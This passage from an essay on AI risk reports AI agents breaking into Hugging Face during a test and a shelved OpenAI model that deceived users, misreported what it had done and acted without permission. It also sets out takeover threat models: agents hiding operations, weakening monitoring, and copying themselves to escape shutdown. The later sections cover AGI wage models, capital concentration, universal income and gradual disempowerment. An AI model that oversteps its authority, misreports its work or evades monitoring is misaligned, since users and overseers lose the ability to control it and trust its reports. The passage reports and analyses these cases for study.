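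None of this shows that the agents had lasting goals of their own. Their projects outlived individual agents, but METR's evidence covers less than a week of work on one kind of test. Its investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The episode also did not clearly test whether the agents would resist shutdown, since a large batch of them stopped at once on 12 July, probably because something external cut them off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

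Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra (2026), drew a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while it handed them more of its work. Such delegation could cost people power even without hostile AI, but in her scenario the agents would be working against the company. She acknowledged that the agents in July were not playing a "long game". This is a large gap, because a takeover of this kind would require an aim that outlasts the test. A commenter suggested more simply that the systems were trying very hard to complete their task. The break-in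 at Hugging Face was the same either way, but an agent with no aim beyond its task has less reason to keep control afterwards.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, and continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

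Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. This supports Carlsmith's claim that misaligned systems can be attractive to use, because customers want persistence, which can lead an agent to overstep. An agent can exceed its authority and misreport its work while trying only to complete the user's task, so this behavior is not evidence of a secret plan. The tests caught the problem before release, but they would be less reliable with a system that behaved well because it knew it was being watched.

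### Extinction or a small share

A takeover would by definition end people's control over the world's course, but it wouldn't have to kill them. Surveys that combine the two outcomes can't show which one researchers expect.

One argument for expecting human extinction is that a superintelligence that kept building would eventually want the energy and materials that keep people alive, and would destroy us by taking them, much as building a dam destroys an anthill in its way. People could also threaten it, at least for a while. Rendall and colleagues argue that nobody could reliably switch off a full superintelligence, since it could copy itself elsewhere or talk its keepers out of it. A weaker system would be in more danger. It might expect people to shut it down, and people might fear that it was about to escape, so each side could have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather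 cooperate.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people would more probably survive in comfort, but with a tiny share of the resources. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would need nothing from people and so wouldn't have that reason to mistreat them. Once it was far stronger than people, keeping them alive and well would take almost none of its resources, so even slight concern for their welfare would be enough. The essay suggests that AI could pick up this much concern from human writing or from partly successful alignment. By analogy, it argues, people probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with almost no effort.

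People would lose nearly everything beyond that share. The essay estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and predicts that AI would take almost all of them. Having limited matter and energy would restrict how far human minds could grow and how long human civilisation could last. On Bostrom's definition, this could still be an existential catastrophe, even though everyone would be comfortable.

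Some commenters on the essay doubted that "slight" concern would be enough. One used an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that enclosed the Sun to capture its energy would lose very little by leaving Earth's share alone. The same fraction of a $200 billion fortune is about $90, yet a stranger who asks a billionaire for $90 will probably not get it. A defender replied that billionaires can't afford to grant every similar request, whereas there is only one humanity to save. This is a good answer if the AI cares about humanity itself. But it might instead care about something related, such as a record of human culture or a few specimens, and people would not get to choose which.

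Timing is a more serious difficulty. An AI would give up the least by keeping people alive once it had an overwhelming advantage, but people would first have to survive the period in which they could still fight back or build a rival. An impatient AI might also use up the Earth first, because its factories would be there. The essay accepts that catastrophe or extinction could come during this transition. It also suggests that the first AGIs might delay superintelligence, since they too would have trouble aligning it, though one commenter expected them to build it quickly.

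Extinction would end people's welfare, usefulness and power, and human values would last only if the machines happened to keep some of them. In the comfortable future, people would survive and live well, but they would not be useful and would have power only over their own affairs. Their values could shape only their own small part of the universe. Their only protection would be their standing, in this case the AI's slight concern for them.

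The survival of humanity may not mean the survival of the people now alive, or even of biological humans. The essay uses "the future of humanity" to mean the future of all the minds that descend from today's civilisation, which might eventually include no biological humans. One participant in the discussion concedes that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and archives.

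### Trade and indifference

A misaligned AI might also find it worthwhile to cooperate with people or leave them alone. Stronger creatures don't always destroy weaker ones, even when their interests conflict. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees because bees pollinate plants. They mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for AI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or stay out of their way.

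These comparisons show that a conflict of goals need not end in extermination, but they are a poor guide to how likely that is, because most pairs of species never compete for anything important. A closer comparison is with species living on land that people wanted, such as rainforest animals. Many of these have fared badly although nobody wished them harm. An indifferent party also becomes more dangerous as its projects grow. Bees are safer because pollination is hard to replace, but an AI that can do everything people do could replace people.

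One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that an AI might preserve people even if they offered nothing in return. Doing so would show that it could be trusted, in case it ever had to deal with aliens, the owners of a simulation it was living in, or later versions of itself. The later versions are the least speculative of these, but they might share its indifference to people and not distrust it for letting them die.

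If people survived through trade, they would be useful and would have some power, since they could refuse to supply what the AI wanted. They would not need standing, but their position would last only until the AI found a cheaper supplier. If the AI ignored them, they could go on governing one another and living by their own values as long as it had no use for the land, water and sunlight they depended on.

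## An economy that no longer needs human labour

AI systems could make people redundant while doing exactly what their owners want. Most adults live on wages, their own or a relative's, and the threat to stop working gives workers some power over employers. If AI can do the same work for less, employers will have no reason to pay those wages or to fear a strike. Most people would then lose their income and their bargaining power.

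This argument fails if AI leaves people enough well-paid work, or if people own enough of the machines to live without working. Two economic models help show what the first would require.

### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. A machine needs very little to add up a spreadsheet but a great deal to walk over rough ground, even though people find that easy. In their model, people can do every task, and machines can do harder ones as technology improves.

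Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), *L* the amount of labour and *A* the general level of technology. As long as labour is scarce, output is

$$Y=A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi}{K}\right)^{r}+(1-\Phi)\left(\frac{1-\Phi}{L}\right)^{r}\right]^{-1/r}$$

The number *r* measures how hard it is for more of one task to make up for less of another. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, it is above zero, so a shortage in one task limits how much the others can add to output. The formula applies until Φ reaches *K*/(*K*+*L*). Beyond that point, so few tasks need people that some workers compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. Output is then *A*(*K*+*L*), and the wage is *A*.

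The table applies the formula with *r*, *A* and *L* at 1, and *K* at 4.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and workers can concentrate on the rest. They fall later because too many workers crowd into too few remaining tasks. By the time machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, wages have fallen by more than half from their peak, even though output has kept rising throughout.

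More capital can reverse the fall in wages. If *K* grows tenfold while a fifth of tasks still need people, the wage rises from 1 to almost 13, because each worker has far more machinery to work with. If machines can do everything, the same growth in capital leaves the wage at 1 and cuts labour's share of income to about 2 per cent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which wages can fall even if automation is never complete.

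Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios for automation. In the first, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, and both output and wages grow at roughly the usual pace for rich countries. In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, collapse before automation is complete and then stay flat while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. In the third, automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, wages also collapse after an initial burst of automation, but many hard tasks remain, and from about the ninth year there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, so wages recover. The 20-year and five-year periods come from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the dates illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

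In the model, workers fare worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Growth in capital then stalls, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always need people. The model also understates the harm to workers in one respect, because it assumes that a single typical household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household gets richer from its machines, but a real family with no savings would not.

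### A ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that enough computing can do any kind of work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do ever more of it. Producing energy and running supply chains are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including literature and hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

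In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

$$Y=A\left(Q+\sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

*Q* is the total amount of computing, and *A* is now the output that one unit of it produces. *H* with the subscript *s* is the number of people with skill *s*, and *c* is the computing it takes to replace one of them. Before AGI, more computing makes workers more valuable because each needs the other. Here they simply add up, so a worker is worth exactly the computing he or she saves:

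$$w_s=A\,c_s$$

People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn even less than this, because higher wages would make it profitable to automate their work too. Wages therefore stop growing while *Q* keeps rising, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴ in total, of which eight billion brains would be a negligible part. He puts the total for today's computers at about 10²¹, so even on the low estimate all human brains together have some 80,000 times as much computing power. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain has, and computer capacity doubled every year, computers would have enough to replace everyone in about 16 years. It could take far less time, because computers do some tasks much more efficiently than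 brains do. Korinek and Suh point out that a sum that takes a computer one operation may take a brain the equivalent of billions.

Restrepo also concludes, more cheerfully, that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce what they used to. If markets already arrange production efficiently, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must have been contributing, and earning, at least that much in the AGI economy.

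The proof doesn't cover individuals, and a worker's pay can drop suddenly when machines master the last task that only people with that skill could do. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce things, but a zone without AGI would have to compete for land and energy with an economy full of machines. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, think the gain to workers is much less certain. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, and they find it unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became complete. They add that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to keep workers from being paid what they contribute.

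Suppose the computing that replaces an hour of somebody's work costs 2 dollars. No employer will pay more than that for the hour, so 2 dollars is the wage ceiling. If the cost halves every year, the ceiling falls to 1 dollar after one year, 50 cents after two and 25 cents after three. At 25 cents an hour, someone who works 2,000 hours a year could earn at most 500 dollars a year.

In Restrepo's model, this need not make the worker poorer, because computing produces everything people buy. If computing gets cheaper, prices fall along with the wage. But the worker could become poorer if some necessities don't get cheaper at the same rate. Suppose a loaf of bread costs 4 dollars, half of it for land and half for work that machines can do. At 2 dollars an hour, the worker earns half a loaf. Three years later the machine work costs 25 cents, but the land still costs 2 dollars, so an hour's wage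 of 25 cents buys only a ninth of a loaf. If machine industries also compete for the land, as Moravec feared they would, the worker can buy even less.

A yearly halving is only an assumption. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year around the turn of the century, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Over the nine years to 2023, however, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, which is equivalent to tripling computing every year.

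The starting cost of automation matters as much as how fast it falls. If automating an hour of work that costs 20 dollars takes 20,000 dollars, the cost has to halve ten times before an employer would consider it. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision in which people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. The analysis is a weaker guide to office work, which a general-purpose language model can often do without being built for the job.

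### Horses and comparative advantage

The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, but engines had pushed the value of their work below the cost of feeding them. Some people expect AI to push human wages below the cost of living in the same way.

A common answer is comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a version in which people are like ants beside an AGI. The AGI might still find it useful to trade with people, because whatever it does itself takes time away from something else.

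Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 reports or 10 meal plans, and an hour of a person's work can produce either one report or one meal plan. Making a meal plan then means giving up 10 reports if the machine does it, but only one if the person does. The machine's owner therefore does best to have it write reports and to trade some of them for the person's meal plans, as long as each plan takes fewer than 10 reports in exchange.

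So there is work for the person, but the wage is tiny. The machine writes 10 reports in six minutes, so an hour of the person's time is worth at most six minutes of computing. If an hour of computing costs a dollar, the person earns at most 10 cents an hour. Ricardo's principle guarantees that both sides gain from the trade, but not that the person can live on the gain, just as horses' comparative advantage over tractors did not guarantee that farmers would keep them.

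Restrepo adds that Ricardo's principle still holds when one trading partner is so much larger that it makes both goods. Its costs then set the prices. An economy with enough computing would produce meal plans as well as reports, and people would have to match its price.

Even the 10 cents may be optimistic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell how hard it would be to integrate human employees into a machine economy. A process that runs at many times human speed might lose more by waiting for a person, or checking their work, than the work is worth, in which case its owner would turn down even free labour.

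The comparison with horses fails in other respects. People can retrain, which helps as long as there are still jobs where machines can't easily replace them. They can also vote and own property, so a low wage doesn't have to mean a low income. And people are sometimes hired because customers want to deal with another person, a source of demand that horses never had.

### Bottlenecks and the human touch

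Even a very capable AI may speed up a job only slightly if it can't do every part. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. He thinks AI is compressing only the middle part, which was perhaps a third of the work. Even if that third took no time, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

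Narayanan expects firms to need decades to reorganise around AI. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little, and they took 40 years to work out that electricity allowed a completely different factory. AI is also less dependable than its test scores suggest. His team found that over roughly two years, while the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, their reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

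These obstacles protect workers for as long as they last. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks that machines can't do keep wages high, and wages collapse when too few of those tasks are left. AI companies are already trying to automate the deciding and the delivering.

Some customers specifically want a human being, and for them no amount of computing is a substitute. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see athletes struggle and achieve. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because a machine made it. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but not for sport. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest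 and judge, which a society might reserve for people. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

Demand of this kind could lift wages above Restrepo's ceiling. If the owners of the machines spent a tenth of their income on concerts, coaching and human company, the total pay for this work would grow as fast as the owners' income. That pay might go to only a few workers, since millions of people can watch the same champion. The workers would also depend on the tastes of the rich, and a generation that grows up with AI companions may care less whether a person is present.

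### What has happened to jobs so far

Narayanan reports no sign that AI is replacing software engineers, although they adopted coding agents early. When he and his colleagues examined layoffs that companies had blamed on AI, every company was under financial pressure and had a reason other than AI to cut staff. Hinton predicted about a decade ago that there would be almost no radiologists within five years, but their number has grown, partly because doctors order more scans now that scans are faster and cheaper. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

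Narayanan is a leading defender of the view that AI is a "normal" technology, and he chose examples that support it. The number of people in an occupation also doesn't measure what they earn or whether firms still hire beginners. His bank teller example is less reassuring than he suggests, because although cash machines let banks open more branches and employ more tellers, teller numbers have since fallen as customers moved online.

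These figures are good evidence against the claim that AI is already causing mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about what happens later, because the pessimistic models also predict good years first. In the table above, the wage is two and a half times its original level when machines can do half of all tasks. The number of American horses kept growing for decades after the railways arrived, because horses were needed to haul goods to and from the stations. Falling pay in occupations where AI can do nearly every task would be better evidence of a coming collapse than the total number of jobs.

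### Owning the machines

If machines do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. With full automation, robots could swing the extra hammers. Capital would no longer need workers, so nothing would push its return down and wages up.

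Incomes would then become at least as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in housing, which can't be used to make robots. Private firms, which small investors usually can't buy into, have grown from 8 to 19 per cent of American corporate capital since 2000.

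Even if everyone earns the same return on their investments, inequality may keep growing because, as Trammell and Patel point out, some people may save more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that overlooks this possibility. It holds that everybody will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so each person's share of total wealth will stay fixed.

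Suppose two people each own a million dollars and earn 10 per cent a year. One spends 3 per cent of her holdings each year, so they grow by 7 per cent. The other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the ratio of their holdings is

$$\frac{1.07^{50}}{1.10^{50}}\approx\frac{29.5}{117.4}\approx 0.25$$

The first owner's welfare has risen every year, and she is now 29 times richer and can afford almost anything she could want. But her share of the pair's combined wealth has fallen from half to a fifth, and after a century it would be about 6 per cent. She has lost power as a result, because she will usually lose if the two owners bid for the same land or fund rival candidates in an election.

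In a summary posted with the essay he wrote with Trammell, Patel says that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up controlling all the galaxies. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate runs several questions together, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investors. The example of the two owners shows why it helps to separate these questions. A lower return, whatever its cause, would not stop their fortunes from diverging. At a 3 per cent return, the holdings of the owner who spends 3 per cent would stay the same while the other's more than quadrupled. Their fortunes would stop diverging only if both owners saved at the same rate, or if something such as a tax or a spendthrift heir intervened.

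The essayist L Rudolf L expects money to buy more power after AGI than it does now. Talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin had more money than SpaceX for most of its history but fell far behind because SpaceX had better people. After AGI, anyone who can pay for the computing could run copies of the best AI researcher or engineer, so a rich investor would no longer need to find gifted people and win them over. Gifted people without money would lose their usual way of challenging the rich. L Rudolf L fears a static society in which whoever held capital at the start stays ahead for good. He doubts voters would correct this, since the great past reductions in inequality came from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues.

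### Whether ownership would last

In these arguments, at least some people stay in charge. Beren Millidge doubts even that in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He accepts that humanity might live as a class of investors on the proceeds of an AI economy, and thinks this may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view. But he doesn't expect it to happen by default if AI systems compete with one another, even if people own all the capital at the start.

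One way he could be right is if AI-run companies took the place of the owner, of the two, who reinvests everything. Companies don't have to spend income on food as people do, so their share of wealth would grow every year without anyone breaking the law. But as long as people own the companies, the reinvested profits still belong to people. Humanity would lose its wealth this way only if AI systems could own property, or if the human owners kept their shares but could no longer control the managers. The second is easier to imagine, because shareholders who can't follow what a company does would struggle to notice when its managers issue new shares that dilute theirs.

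A reply under the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares people to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept their dominance for a few more decades by blocking the industrial revolution. The commenter points out that the aristocrats did not all have the same interests. A landowner with coal under his fields gained by investing in mines, even if industry weakened landowners as a group. Similarly, each investor may earn more by letting an AI manage everything, but if all investors do so, they may lose control together.

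Ownership also depends on somebody enforcing it. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI dominant enough to do everything would leave property law stable enough to keep the same families rich. He thinks an outright AI disaster is more likely. He is right that nobody should take the law's survival for granted, but it could survive alongside such an AI if the AI were obedient and enforced it. Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows if Piketty's account comes true.

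A legal system can protect property in general and still take it from the weak. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the British Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common land into private farms. Many villagers lost grazing rights their families had used for generations, while the landowners' titles became more secure. Property rights may therefore last because the most powerful owners need them, if only against one another, yet fail to protect weaker owners. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a danger he considers unlikely but serious, that AGI could concentrate the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. People whose income came only from shares would then rely on courts that faced few consequences for ruling against them.

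### The cost of a universal income

Since many people own almost nothing, the usual proposal is a universal income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. The United States has about 340 million people and produces roughly 30 trillion dollars in goods and services a year. Paying every resident 1,000 dollars a month would cost about 4.1 trillion dollars a year, nearly 14 per cent of output and more than half of what the federal government now spends.

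Fast growth would make the payment much easier to afford. If the economy grew by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations of AGI, it would be about five times as large after ten years, and the same payment would take less than 3 per cent of output. At ordinary growth of 2 per cent, it would take 11 per cent. But with fast growth, the combined share of national income going to people who lived on the payment alone would also fall to less than 3 per cent. Keeping their original share would require raising the payment to more than 60,000 dollars a year.

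Governments would also need another source of revenue, because they now raise much of it by taxing wages. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, and that it would have to be global. If one country taxed capital heavily and its neighbour did not, owners would have a reason to move their data centres to the neighbour.

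A national payment would not help people in countries that own few machines. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because they have plenty of underused labour, which new equipment quickly makes more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace the labour. L Rudolf L calculates that 1 per cent of American billionaires' wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of 500,000 dollars once that wealth had doubled 16 times. This would not take long if the economy doubled every few months, but at 18 per cent growth a year it would take about 67 years. The billionaires could also choose not to give the money.

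Restrepo mentions the alternative of treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Alaska has done something similar with its oil since 1982, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a state fund. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Most Alaskans had other income to fall back on, but people in an economy without wages would not.

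## Governments and cultures that no longer depend on people

Alaskans who lost half their dividend could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore it. But votes protect people only as long as those in power have to respect the result. In *Gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them, and that AI could end that dependence. The paper makes the same argument about the economy and culture. The argument does not require any AI system to rebel, or AI to improve suddenly.

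Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though unevenly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because every office, factory and newspaper depends on people who have families, need to eat and can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unintentional influence matters more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

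If AI does the work, people lose both kinds of influence. Strikes no longer put pressure on employers, and an office staffed by machines can run without anyone's consent. Where these systems already reward conduct that hurts people, such as selling addictive products, AI would pursue the rewards more effectively than people do. Losing influence in one system also weakens it in the others, because wealth buys political influence and governments shape culture. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that depending on machines need not lead to this, and that the loss is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence.

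Much of the argument therefore depends on the historical claim that institutions have treated people well because they needed them. If governments also had other reasons, such as moral conviction or habit, those reasons might still apply after automation.

### What states get from their citizens

Most governments are funded mainly by taxes that come, directly or indirectly, from people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy and educated. Suppose schooling costs a government 50,000 dollars per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by 300,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back 90,000. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to 30,000, the government gets back only 9,000, and one that cared only about revenue would stop paying for schooling. Real governments would lose this financial reason to run schools, though they have other reasons.

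Rulers also need soldiers and police who will obey them. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup it was meant to support collapsed within days. Automated forces would not refuse for reasons of conscience unless someone designed them to. AI surveillance could also let a government predict a protest and stop it before it grew, weakening the threat of revolution.

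The law depends on people too. Legislators write it, judges interpret it, and officials use discretion when applying a rule would be cruel or absurd. If AI systems drafted and applied the law, it could become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand it.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate their work. Machines are cheaper and quicker, and a country that kept human officials might fall behind its rivals. Rulers would also gain control, since an AI official that worked as intended would not take bribes, build a following or object on principle.

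In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, services improve and elections continue. Politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Voters would then be much like a constitutional monarch, who approves what others have decided. In the more extreme outcome, the state works mainly to preserve itself and treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

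### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI with oil. They expect a small group of people to stay in charge of the machines, at least for a while, and worry that this group would have no reason to invest in everyone else.

A rentier state gets its income mainly from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. Oil provides about 75 per cent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine attribute this largely to incentives, since a ruler funded by resource exports needs roads to the port but has little to gain from good schools.

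One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weak because those minerals are still in the ground and the country has suffered long wars.

Drago and Laine take a better test from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Yet from 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

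A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them. Eibl and Hertog think rulers who fear a revolt spend money on public welfare, while those who feel safe share it with a small circle. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The figures on child deaths make that very hard to believe of Oman, although Omanis had no way to vote their ruler out.

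Norwegians have both wealth and power. Their oil fund is worth more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars per person, and they can dismiss the government that manages it. But Norway was a stable democracy with capable and mostly honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

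This should encourage today's democracies, which would have their institutions in place before the AI revenue arrived. But Norway is only a partial precedent, because it still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army, police and ministries. AI could replace people in all of these. Drago and Laine add that oil, unlike AI, runs out, which gives countries like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries.

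They also doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman. A ruler who bought off the public could return to repression later, and one with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might not need to fear the public at all. They therefore expect autocracies with such AI to neglect their people, and think democracy is probably necessary to prevent this.

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to care about people. The timing makes sense given Norway's experience. But a government that relied on this tax for its revenue would itself be a rentier state. It could pay for people's welfare but would still not depend on them.

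### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes and recruits. Weapons may have had a similar effect much earlier. Drago and Laine draw on work by Morgan MacInnes and others about bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much larger armies. After armies adopted it, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. If only a few people could control AI weapons, power would be concentrated more as it was with bronze.

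The history of voting rights gives this theory mixed support. In 1918, after conscripting millions, Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women. The same law took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years, so Parliament evidently saw a connection between fighting and voting. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam.

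A government's need for people has sometimes helped them win the vote, but it has been neither necessary nor sufficient. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Prussia conscripted its young men throughout the later nineteenth century, yet until 1918 it weighted votes for its own parliament by how much tax each man paid. Black Americans paid taxes and fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s.

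The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have defended another explanation, that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. This offers little comfort if governments no longer need human soldiers, because a revolution is more likely to succeed when soldiers may refuse to shoot.

Rights can outlast the conditions that helped to create them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took away anyone's vote because of it. Governments also get little work from pensioners but go on paying them, partly because pensioners vote. These cases don't fully test what would happen if a government stopped needing nearly all its citizens at once, which no country has yet done. The governments still needed other citizens' work and taxes, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day.

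### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They describe it as a kind of evolution in which ideas compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed human carriers. A good recipe spread because it fed people, while a cult that killed all its members died with them. This limited how harmful an idea could be and still survive, but only very loosely, since ideologies have led people to commit genocide.

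AI can write stories, choose which ones people see and, increasingly, read them. A harmful idea could then survive without human followers if AI systems could easily process it and pass it on. AI could also test thousands of versions of a slogan or a conspiracy theory to find the one that best exploits human weaknesses. Societies took decades to learn to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and they might have much less time to adapt to harmful ideas spread by AI.

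People would have good reasons to let this happen. An AI companion can seem to have unlimited patience, which few friends have. AI can make songs and articles cheaply and fit them to one person's taste. Once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids AI misses a great deal.

In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but has little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. At the extreme, machines produce culture mainly for one another, and people either cannot follow it or are used in that culture's conflicts.

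The extreme outcome seems to require people to lose their economic power first. As long as people have money to spend, whoever makes songs and films has to please them, even if machines do the composing. Culture made by machines for machines would matter to people mainly if the machines controlled resources or made decisions for those who did. Until then, the greater danger is culture that pleases people but harms them, a familiar problem that AI could make much worse.

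### How one loss leads to another

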